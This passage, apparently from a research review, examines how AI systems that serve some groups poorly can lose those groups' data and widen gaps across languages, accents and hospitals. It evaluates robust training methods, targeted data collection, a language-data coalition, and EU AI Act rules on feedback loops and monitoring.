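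Data on AI adoption measure behaviour on a much larger scale, but by country rather than by person. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares 147 countries and territories using records from Microsoft's software. In 2025, about 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI in countries whose dominant language has little digital text, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere.

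Other factors explain most of that difference. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, Misra and colleagues estimate that a low-resource language lowers the share of AI users by 2.1 percentage points. Without this disadvantage, use in those countries would be about 20 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 38 percent). Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* gives Malawi and Laos as examples of countries where use is lower even after such adjustments.

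The estimate is fragile. Misra and colleagues used four statistical methods and found effects between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of the four confidence intervals just included zero. After weighting to make the two groups of countries comparable, the comparison group carried about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries. They didn't adjust for education, although they mention that better-educated countries tend to adopt AI earlier.

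Assigning one language to each country also misclassifies some countries. Nigeria and Haiti count as high-resource, presumably because of English and French, although many people there mainly speak other languages. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the paper elsewhere lists Indonesian among languages with a moderate amount of text. If such mistakes are random, they probably make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

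Even a precise estimate would not show that a language loses training data. A Malawian who uses a chatbot in English counts as a user but adds no Chichewa to the chatbot's records. Low use could also mean that people never started using AI, while the retention model is about people who start and then leave.

Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the language gap between 2024 and 2025. They estimated a change of 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. Since the gap is about 2 points, it could have grown or shrunk considerably without their detecting it.

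More recent figures compare richer and poorer regions without adjusting for anything. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news article about Microsoft's next report.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
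| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The difference in AI use between the two regions has widened, as both reports say, but the ratio has hardly changed because use has grown by similar proportions in both. Much of the gap comes from internet access. About 90 percent of people in the Global North and 66 percent in the Global South use the internet. Assuming only internet users can use AI, roughly 31 percent of them in the North and 23 percent in the South do, a ratio of 1.3.

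Some evidence also suggests that people use AI more when it improves in their language. Microsoft reports that the share of people using AI rose by 43 percent in South Korea and 34 percent in Japan between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 18 percent worldwide. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 20 percentage points lower in Japanese than in English on a standard test of knowledge, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within 2 points of each other. Microsoft attributes part of the growth to these improvements. This is only a correlation, however, and new national policies that took effect in Japan around the same time could also explain some of the growth there.

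Japanese already had plenty of text, so its progress is weak evidence about languages with almost none. But use also rose by 31 percent in Laos, faster than in the world as a whole, even though Lao is a low-resource language and Microsoft had named Laos as one of two countries held back by language. Lao may have benefited from progress in Thai, a close relative.

### Clinical models that change their own records

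In hospitals, a model can change later data without driving anyone away, because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 20 percent of patients with certain test results would deteriorate without early treatment. A model alerts doctors to every patient whose risk is above 15 percent, and early treatment prevents half of the cases. New records will show a risk of 10 percent for patients with those test results, and a model trained on them will stop alerting doctors to these patients. If doctors then stop treating them early, the risk returns to 20 percent until the model is retrained again and the alerts resume.

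This feedback loop is strongest where the model is accurate and doctors act on it. A hospital whose doctors ignore a poor model keeps records that the model hasn't altered, so the loop doesn't necessarily favour data-rich hospitals.

A small hospital's patients could still be harmed if it shares a model with a large hospital. Suppose the large hospital treats patients early and supplies 90 percent of the records, while the small one lacks the staff to do so and supplies 10 percent. The combined records show a risk of 11 percent, so the retrained model gives no alert at either hospital, even though the small hospital's patients still have a risk of 20 percent.

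These figures are calculated from invented numbers. A field test would need records from hospitals that introduced the same model at different times, and the records would have to show which alerts led to treatment. Researchers could then separate the model's effect from other changes in care, and check whether the model became worse when retrained on records that its use had affected.

### The growing number of models in English

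Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, tracked the number of models and datasets in 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They used archived copies of the site from each December from 2020 to either 2024, according to their main figure, or 2025, according to the text. The lowest-ranked languages gained an average of 4.15 models a year, while English gained up to 50,000.

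These counts measure developers' behaviour, not users'. They also measure effort rather than quality, since a model that lists a language may work badly in it. Many models list dozens of languages, which makes the distribution look more equal. Occhini and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same amount and close to 1 if one language has nearly everything. The coefficient rose from 0.910 to 0.966 when they counted only models and datasets that each cover a single language.

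The loop would widen the gap between languages' model counts, but the gap could also widen without any feedback. Suppose developers add 50,000 English models and four models in a small language every year because English has a larger market. After five years, English has 250,000 and the small language has 20. The gap is five times what it was after one year, even though model quality had no effect and the ratio never changed. The gap could widen even if the small language grew faster in proportion. Going from four models to eight would double its count, while adding 50,000 models to 250,000 would increase the English count by only 20%.

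Occhini and colleagues' formal test doesn't show whether languages gain models through a "rich-get-richer" process. They rank the languages from most models to fewest, plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the rank, and treat a significant downward slope as support for such a process. But counts sorted from most to fewest must slope downward, whatever process produced them.

Population, wealth and investment help explain how many models a language has. Among languages with at least one model, those with ten times as many speakers have about twice as many models, and speaker numbers explain about 30 percent of the variation. A combined measure of social conditions and internet access also predicted the number of models, even after accounting for existing text and datasets.

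Public support may explain some of the exceptions. Breton has about 200,000 speakers and as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million. Several Saami languages also have many models for their number of speakers. Occhini and colleagues attribute the high number of models for small European languages to the European Union's support for minority languages.

They also identify 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language technologies but appear ready for more. Some have enough text, and others have dictionaries, grammars or recordings. For these languages, the immediate obstacle may be a lack of investment rather than a lack of data.

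Investment could still form its own feedback loop. If a poor product attracts few users, a company may see little reason to pay for a better one. One test would be to compare pairs of languages with similar populations, incomes and internet access, where one language in each pair received early funding for an unrelated reason. If the funded languages' lead kept growing after that funding ended, that would be better evidence of a loop than the total counts are.

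### Following one product through the loop

None of these studies follows a single product through the whole loop. That would require measuring the model's errors for each group, the group's later use of the product, the data it contributed to the next training set, and the next model's errors for that group. The evidence for one step often comes from people with certain accents and the evidence for another from whole countries, so combining it doesn't show that every step occurs for the same group.

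The sudden setbacks that Metzger and colleagues found in new speech recognisers could provide a way to test for the loop. If an update made a product worse for one accent, its maker could check whether those speakers used it less over the following months than other users did. It could then train one model on the recordings from those months and another with those speakers' share restored, and compare the models' errors. Slow changes such as rising incomes could not easily explain the result, because the drop in quality would be sudden.

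### Diminishing returns to data

Even if badly served groups supply less data, the gap in service may not compound, because each additional example usually helps less than the one before. Suppose a group's error falls in proportion to one over the square root of its number of recordings:

$$e_g = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Suppose group A has 10,000 recordings and an error rate of 2 percent, while group B has 100 recordings and an error rate of 20 percent. If both groups get 100 times as much data, their error rates fall to 0.2 and 2 percent. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 1.8, although B's error rate is still ten times A's. A product that was unusable for people in group B might become a good one.

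With these error rates, the gap in error between A and B narrows as long as B's data grow at more than about a tenth of A's percentage rate. If A's data grow by 10 percent and B's by 2 percent, A's error falls by about 0.09 points and B's by about 0.2. B's share of the data can therefore fall while the gap narrows.

The gap doesn't shrink if B's data don't grow. If only A gets 100 times as much data, the gap rises from 18 points to 19.8. The gap may also shrink less than expected if returns diminish faster than assumed here. For skin lesions in older patients, Rolf and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.20 instead of 0.5. With that exponent, 100 times as much data for both groups would reduce an 18-point gap only to about 7. More data in the same proportions doesn't help when a single model can't fit both groups well, as with the thermostat that stays at −0.8.

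Diminishing returns also weaken the feedback loop itself. Suppose each group's error is proportional to $n_g^{-p}$, and the data it supplies for the next round are proportional to its number of potential users multiplied by $e_g^{-k}$. A larger $k$ means that users react more strongly to errors. If $r_t$ is the ratio of A's data to B's in round $t$ and $a$ is the ratio of their potential users, then

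$$r_{t+1} = a\,r_t^{\,kp}$$

If A and B have equal numbers of potential users, $a$ is 1, and the gap compounds only if $kp$ is greater than 1. In the table, A starts with 100 times as much data as B, and $p$ is 0.5, following the square-root law.

| $k$ | Starting ratio | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 31,623 |

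For the gap to grow under this law, a 1 percent rise in error would have to reduce a group's supply of data by more than 2 percent, or by more than 5 percent if the exponent is 0.20. The gap is therefore less likely to keep growing when error falls slowly with more data, but a small group also has a harder time catching up.

A loop too weak to make a difference grow without limit can still enlarge it. If A has ten times as many potential users as B and $k$ is 1, the ratio of their data settles at 100. These calculations are a rough guide to the scarcity of examples, which the retention model leaves out. They assume that developers discard old data, that a group's error depends only on its own examples, and that there is no limit on how much data its members can supply.

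### Training data that don't come from users

The loop is also weaker if developers get their data from sources other than their users. Language models learn largely from the open web, so a model can improve in a language before many speakers of that language use the model. South Korea may be an example. Microsoft says that ChatGPT use surged there after the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean.

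Outside data don't help much if they are unequal in the same way. English dominates the web, although Misra and colleagues put its native speakers at only about 5 percent of the world's population. In smaller languages, web text may also contain a lot of poor machine translation. A company that trained on the web instead of its own records might still have too little good data in those languages.

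Outside data may also differ from the way people use the product. Occhini and colleagues found that whether a language had a Bible translation significantly predicted how many models it had. A Bible translation provides carefully checked text in languages that have little else, but little of it resembles what people say to a product, such as a request to set a timer or a question about a phone bill. Users' own records would provide such sentences, but a developer loses that source when people leave.

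Finally, people decide which data to collect. A company might spend less on languages with few users, and if those users then left, there would be less outside data too. But these decisions don't always follow demand. Occhini and colleagues note that Microsoft's translation service added Klingon, a language invented for the *Star Trek* films, in May 2013, when Somali and Igbo still had no machine translation. Public funding can also support languages with little commercial value.

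### Rival services

When people leave one service for another, their data may move with them. Dean and colleagues study this situation, in which competing services come to specialise in different groups. They also allow for a "null learner", which represents not using any service. People who choose it supply data to nobody. The voice studies contain more examples of this than of switching, since participants typed their messages or dropped their questions. A rival that worked well enough could also attract these people back.

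Services can specialise only once they differ in some way, as the two competing thermostats did. If both thermostats learn from the same data, they may both start at −0.8. Members of the smaller group then have no reason to prefer either one, and both thermostats will stay at −0.8 until some accident makes one slightly better for that group. Competition between speech recognition companies has so far not closed most of the gaps between accents that Metzger and colleagues tracked.

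A rival must also be able to afford to serve the neglected group. Dean and colleagues assume a fixed number of services and ignore the cost of starting one. A language with 60,000 speakers may not attract any company, however badly the existing products work. Building on a general model reduces the cost considerably, as it did when Whisper was adapted to Jamaican Patois, but someone still had to collect and transcribe 43 hours of speech first.

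The theory also sets aside the problem of small samples. In Dean and colleagues' model, a service that attracts only one group learns that group's pattern correctly, however small the group is. In practice, such a service might have too few examples, especially if it trained from scratch without other groups' data. Its users might then return to the general service, which fits them less well in principle because it is a compromise between groups, but has much more data.

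Users also need to be free to switch. Dean and colleagues give the example of a group that always keeps 20 percent of its activity with one service, regardless of quality. For some people the figure is close to 100 percent, because their employer chose the software or their phone works well with only one assistant. A nurse who must dictate notes into a hospital's speech recogniser will keep supplying recordings even if it works badly. Such forced use can prevent the loss of data that would start a Matthew effect, but it also keeps a better rival from getting the data it needs to specialise.

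## Ways to stop the gap from compounding

Developers could train a model to serve small groups better with the data they already have. They could also deliberately collect data from those groups, so that the next model doesn't depend only on the people who kept using the last one. Regulators could require developers to check for feedback loops and correct any they find. These remedies address different parts of the feedback loop, so one can succeed while the rest of the loop continues.

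### Training for the worst case

Changing the training objective is meant to keep a shared model from serving data-poor groups worse. Anti-Matthew fairness does this for hospitals, but the server has to know which hospital each loss came from. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed using distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which needs no group labels. It minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original.

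Each example starts with a weight of 1. A reweighting raises some weights and lowers others but keeps their average at 1. The chi-squared distance of a reweighting is the average squared difference between the new weights and 1. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of users. To make the data represent only that group, one would give its members a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 0, which is a distance of $0.1\times 9^2+0.9\times 1^2=9$. All the reweightings within a distance $r$ form a "ball" of radius $r$ around the original data $P$, and DRO uses the worst one:

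$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta;r)=\max_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\ell(\theta;Z)$$

If the radius is at least 9, the ball includes the reweighting for every group that makes up at least a tenth of users. None of those groups can then have an average loss above $R_{\text{dro}}$, so reducing $R_{\text{dro}}$ lowers the limit for all of them. Developers only have to choose $\alpha_{\min}$, the smallest share of users a group can make up and still be protected. Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius at $(1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2$, which is 81 when $\alpha_{\min}$ is a tenth and so more cautious than the 9 needed here.

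The table shows the results of applying DRO to the single thermostat, with 90 percent of users in group A at −1 and 10 percent in group B at +1. The figures come from solving the objective for this example.

| Radius | Greatest possible weight on B | Setting | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average-loss training) | 10% | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 25% | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
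| 1 | 40% | −0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 9 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Developers don't have to search through all the reweightings, because the worst case has a simpler form:

$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta;r)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+r}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\right\}$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, which makes $\eta$ a threshold. Examples with losses below it have no influence on training, and the influence of the others is proportional to how far they exceed it. With a threshold of 0.95, an example with a loss of 0.90 has no influence, and one with a loss of 1.95 has ten times the influence of one with a loss of 1.05. In practice, developers pick a threshold, train the model to minimise the average squared excess, and then try other thresholds to find the one that gives the lowest value of the whole expression. (Hashimoto and colleagues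 print a larger constant in place of $\sqrt{1+r}$, which gives a looser but still valid ceiling.)

The ceiling can be far above the losses of the groups that developers have in mind. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of users and its members have a loss of 3. If another tenth of users, all in group A, have a loss of 5, the worst reweighting will give them the most weight, and training will concentrate on them rather than on B. The method works best when losses differ more between groups than within them.

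Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that if every group's loss stays low enough in each round, no group falls below a chosen minimum share of users. For example, suppose half of the newcomers belong to each of two groups, no group ever keeps more than 90 percent of its members, and developers want each group to remain at least 20 percent of users. If both groups start above that share, neither will fall below it as long as each keeps at least 75 percent of its members per round. They concede that this condition would be hard for developers to check.

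They then tested DRO on the simulated classifier whose accuracy for one group had collapsed after about 300 rounds of average-loss training. With DRO, accuracy for the minority group held at about 80 percent, and it was still 75 percent when that group supplied only 1 percent of the data. In a second simulation with three groups, average-loss training always ended with one group dominating, while DRO brought the groups back to equal shares.

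Unlike the thermostat example, both simulations had a compromise that suited every group reasonably well. DRO would hold the thermostat at 0 and stop the gap from growing, but with the retention function used earlier, 63 percent of each group would still leave in every round.

### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They took 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into two dialects, African American English and what they called Standard American English. The software used a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. They trained the model on five mixtures of the tweets, in which African American English made up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 percent. They used each mixture once with average-loss training and once with DRO, which produced ten systems.

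They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker used one system to retype ten tweets in one dialect, clicking letters on an on-screen keyboard and accepting suggestions they found useful. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, which gave 1,000 responses.

A survey then asked whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing, and the researchers treated the share who said yes as the retention rate. They joined the results for the five mixtures with a curve and used it to simulate how the number of users in each group would change over many rounds. With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority dialect was 4.0 out of 5 and retention was 85 percent, compared with 3.7 and 70 percent under average-loss training. Satisfaction and retention for the other dialect fell only slightly.

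If the difference in retention lasted, a group that keeps 85 percent of its members per round would end up twice as large as one that keeps 70 percent, given the same steady supply of newcomers.

But the workers only said, after one short task, whether they intended to keep using a product, and nobody actually stayed or left. The researchers also assigned the dialects at random, so many workers were probably copying a dialect they didn't write themselves. The later rounds were only simulated because, as Hashimoto and colleagues explain, a live test over many rounds would have cost too much.

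The satisfaction score is also an indirect measure of how workers felt about the suggestions. According to the paper's appendix, it comes from a question about how happy they were with the whole paid task, so it could also reflect the pay or the awkward keyboard. The survey had one question about satisfaction with the suggestions, but the researchers used it to catch careless answers.

The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss doesn't give slang extra weight, so the system with the lower loss may not be the one people prefer to keep.

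### Outliers, loans and admissions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives extra weight to examples with high loss. Examples from a badly served group usually have high loss, but so do mislabelled examples. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method could protect unknown groups without also amplifying errors in the data.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) compared distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with average-loss training on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO was less accurate, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. After they removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples, repeatedly taking out those with the highest losses, DRO became accurate and stable. When they reversed 20 percent of the remaining labels, average-loss training got slightly worse and DRO got much worse.

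The proposed remedy, DORO, ignores the small fraction of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group, with average accuracy in brackets. In CelebA, the task was to identify blond hair in pictures of celebrities. In CivilComments, it was to identify toxic online comments.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | DRO | DORO |
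|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% (69.3%) | 67.3% (67.9%) | 69.2% (69.6%) |
| CelebA | 53.9% (95.0%) | 67.8% (83.9%) | 68.3% (82.2%) |
| CivilComments | 64.6% (92.0%) | 65.6% (90.1%) | 67.2% (90.1%) |

DRO's benefit varied between datasets. On CelebA, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 14 points but lowered average accuracy by 11. On CivilComments, its gain was within the margin of error. DORO did slightly better than DRO throughout, but it could discard a real minority. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8 percent of the pictures, so a filter that drops the 1 percent of pictures with the highest losses could remove the whole group if its losses were high enough. Researchers have since looked for efficient algorithms with guaranteed limits on the error that outliers cause, in theoretical work such as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*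 (2025).

Zhai and colleagues also found that DRO still needs group labels to decide when to stop training. Accuracy changed so much during training that the stopping point mattered a lot, and they chose it using validation data with group labels. None of the label-free methods they tried for choosing it was satisfactory.

Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The people for whom the model's losses are highest may not be those society has treated unfairly. In lending, they might be prosperous borrowers who defaulted unexpectedly. DRO also can't give extra weight to applicants the lender refused, because the data has no repayment records for them.

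### When developers know the groups

If developers do have group labels, they can minimise the highest group loss directly. This method, group DRO, has the same objective as agnostic federated learning, with groups in place of clients. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. How often each combination occurs in the records depends on which tests doctors happened to order, so there is little reason for the model to work better for patients with common combinations.

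The groups can also be sets of problems instead of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty to stop easy ones from dominating a language model's training. This addresses the imbalance found when models train on their own correct answers, but it gives no guarantee to any group of users.

Group DRO can fail with large neural networks because the model memorises the few minority examples. Its training loss for that group is then almost zero, which leaves the method nothing to correct, even though the model still makes many mistakes on new examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this problem and notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example.

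Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with higher loss, can also favour a group that the model already serves well. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on sets of six languages and treated each language as a group. The usual loss for such systems tends to be higher for longer recordings, even when the transcript has few mistakes. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight although it was one of the best-recognised languages. Group DRO increased the error rate of the worst-served language in 7 of 14 tests and the average error rate in all 14.

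Bartelds and colleagues corrected this by comparing languages using batches with about the same total length of audio, and by making a language's weight grow more slowly the larger that weight already was. Suppose three languages have constant losses of 1, 2 and 5. Ordinary group DRO would eventually give all the weight to the third language. With a smoothing constant of 0.1, their formula settles at weights of about 6, 23 and 71 percent, so the other two languages still influence training.

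The new method lowered the worst language's error rate in every test. The largest improvement was for Cantonese, where the share of wrong characters fell from 97.2 to 51.4 percent. A system with that error rate is still not much use, and Bartelds and colleagues acknowledge that recognisers need further work before they are practical for many more languages. Japanese and Mandarin were also among the worst-served languages, including in tests with one hour of speech per language. Accuracy therefore differed between languages even when the amount of data was the same, and the languages that needed help were not always those with little data elsewhere.

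### Deciding whose data to collect

Targeted collection adds new examples from people, which a new training objective or corrective sampling does not. It counters two causes of compounding by reducing the initial inequality in data and by giving developers training data from people other than their remaining users.

In 2018, an audit called *Gender Shades* exposed high error rates for some groups in commercial face-analysis systems. Rolf and colleagues recount that companies responded by collecting more data from those groups, which reduced the errors and often also raised overall accuracy.

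A developer with a limited budget has to decide how to divide it. Under Rolf and colleagues' approximate law, in which the part of a group's error that depends on its own data falls as $\sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p}$, the lowest average error comes from giving group $g$ a share of the data proportional to

$$\left(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2\right)^{1/(p+1)}$$

where $\gamma_g$ is its share of the population and $\sigma_g^2$ measures how much error its own data can remove. The table applies this to a group that makes up 10 percent of the population.

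| Exponent $p$ | Share of the data if $\sigma^2$ is equal | Share if the small group's $\sigma^2$ is four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.47 | 18% | 37% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 34% |

The formula minimises only average error. A developer who wants to help the worst-served group has to predict how each group's error will fall. Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample was enough to make that prediction.

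One study tried to predict ratings from book reviews in two genres, history and fantasy. It used a pilot of 2,500 reviews per genre to estimate how the error for each genre changes with the amount of data, then calculated the mix of reviews that should minimise the error for the worse-off genre. On average, this mix served that genre better than equal shares or population shares did, without increasing overall error. But the recommended mix depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the share recommended for one genre ranged from 0.002 to 82 percent over ten pilots. A developer would be safer buying data in stages and updating the estimates after each stage.

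Developers can also check in advance whether a group's share of the training data is likely to matter. Alloula and colleagues found that two large X-ray models represented images of patients of different genders or races fairly similarly, but not images taken with different procedures or from different angles. As they predicted, balancing the training data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by procedure or angle raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points.

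They recommend spending money on balancing the data where the differences between groups are large, and otherwise on more and better data. They also warn that people could misuse such results to avoid investing in marginalised groups. Their tests compared broad categories, such as white and non-white, which could hide a smaller group that needs its own data.

Some unequal mixtures of data are also good targets. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of a simplified classifier for almost 118,000 mixtures of four groups. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 92.1 percent across the groups, and about a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8 percent. If one group is very expensive to record, a developer may therefore have cheaper options that work almost as well.

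One method estimates how easily a model can tell the relevant features apart, then calculates which change in the mix of training examples would raise accuracy fastest. Researchers tested it on pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Repeating examples until all four combinations of bird and background were equally common left accuracy for the worst-served group at about 37 percent. Repeating them in the calculated proportions raised it to 54 percent.

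The researchers chose a starting mix for which their theory predicted a large advantage over balancing, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. In a related test, they removed examples instead of repeating them, but the printed results for equal shares can't be right, because the average across groups (77.7 percent) is lower than the result for the worst group (83.7 percent).

### The Gates Foundation's language coalition

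The largest recent plan for collecting data concerns languages. On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF and the African research network Masakhane. The goal of their joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, is that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages will be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice".

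The partners intend to start four kinds of work within a year:

- building shared language data that any developer can use under open licences
- creating tests that measure progress towards the goal
- turning the data into working models and applications
- protecting privacy, consent and communities' control over their data

According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), Google has been funding Project Vaani, an effort to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India. Collecting speech on this scale takes a lot of fieldwork. Local partners make the recordings, which cover dialects as well as languages. In the same article, an Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular".

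If it works, the coalition would supply data that doesn't depend on whether people already use a product. But the partners hadn't settled its governance when they announced it. A secretariat will track what each partner has promised, and the foundation may "nudge" them to fill gaps. The joint commitment doesn't list what each partner will contribute or define how accurate a tool must be before someone counts as able to use it.

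A goal measured in people also favours large languages. Adding Bengali would bring the partners hundreds of millions of people closer to 3.4 billion, while adding a language with 60,000 speakers would contribute about 0.002 percent of that total. The smallest languages could fall further behind even if the coalition reached its goal.

The commitment also calls for consent, local ownership and investment in local research. The case for these is partly moral. Developers built many AI tools from text they took from the web without asking the people who wrote it, and E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, called this the "original sin". Her organisation lets communities share recordings and text on their own terms. Rolf and colleagues add that collecting data from particular groups can subject them to unwelcome surveillance.

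Local ownership of data could also weaken the feedback loop. A community that only hands over recordings depends on a company's continued interest in its language. If local researchers hold the data and know how to use them, they can correct errors, add new recordings and build another product when the company's version is poor. Data in a small language can deteriorate when few people can check them, as happened with the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

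However, community ownership of data may conflict with open access to it. The coalition wants to let every developer use the shared data, which would help small companies compete. But once a community has released recordings under an open licence, it has little control over who trains on them or for what purpose. Tighter licences would give the community more control but leave less data for training the next model.

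### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of some systems to address feedback loops, whereas other remedies rely on developers choosing to act. Article 15(4) applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops.

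High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and admission to education, so the rule covers the lender that learns only from the borrowers it accepts. It usually wouldn't cover an ordinary voice assistant or translation tool, although much of the evidence about unequal service comes from such products. Under the rules in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a provider can also conclude that a system in a listed category isn't high-risk, as long as it documents that assessment before release and registers the system.

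Under this wording, a company that retrains its model once a year and releases it as a new version could also argue that its product doesn't learn after release and so falls outside the rule. A biased output that becomes a training label clearly influences a later input, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a user who leaves and supplies no later input.

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes. The European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, no provider has to comply with Article 15(4) yet.

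The Act also requires providers to monitor systems after release. One of its explanatory recitals (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says this monitoring is key to addressing risks from systems that keep learning. Providers must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A speech recogniser that gets slightly worse for one accent every year might never cause a reportable incident, so its provider would have to check for the decline. The recital also exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces from monitoring, which could make feedback loops in predictive policing harder for providers to detect.

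### What a provider would have to measure

The gap can compound when nothing offsets the loop. Monitoring can help developers offset it, because they are unlikely to correct a gap they can't see. They would need to track error, retention and data quality for each group and compare them from one release to the next. The table uses invented numbers for a speech recogniser whose average error is falling.

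| Release | Average error | Error for B | A's users active after six months | B's users active after six months | B's recordings longer than a short command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 14% | 85% | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 15% | 86% | 77% | 34% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 17% | 88% | 72% | 27% |

The average would suggest steady progress. The other columns show a group that is getting worse service, leaving faster and supplying less useful speech.

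To measure error, the provider needs test recordings with transcripts that people have checked, because labels from the previous model can hide a decline, as they did in the experiments on model collapse. The provider also needs to keep some recordings the same from year to year, because the remaining users may be those the system already understood. It needs to add new recordings too, since how people speak and what they ask for will change.

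Retention figures should separate people who leave because of errors from those who leave for other reasons. To measure how errors affect departures, a provider could release an improvement to a random half of one group's users a few weeks early. Suppose those users see 20 percent fewer errors and leave 10 percent less often than the other half. In the thermostat example, the equal state became unstable at roughly this level of response. A real product would have a different threshold, but the provider would at least have measured the response.

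To measure data quality as well as quantity, the provider could track how many labels people have checked, how long and varied the recordings are, and how often speakers use features of their own dialect. It could then notice when a group keeps using the device but avoids its usual grammar, because the group's recordings would become less varied. A lender could similarly track the share of each group's applicants whose repayment outcomes it observes.

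Many services avoid collecting the information about accent, ethnicity or income that these comparisons require. They could instead pay volunteers to share it for testing. Before it was amended, the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act replaces a reference to that provision with one to a new Article 4a.

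Small groups also need larger test samples than their share of users would provide. If a recogniser gets 20 percent of a group's commands wrong, a test with 100 commands has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, too wide to detect any of the changes in the table. With 2,000 commands, the margin is less than 2 points.
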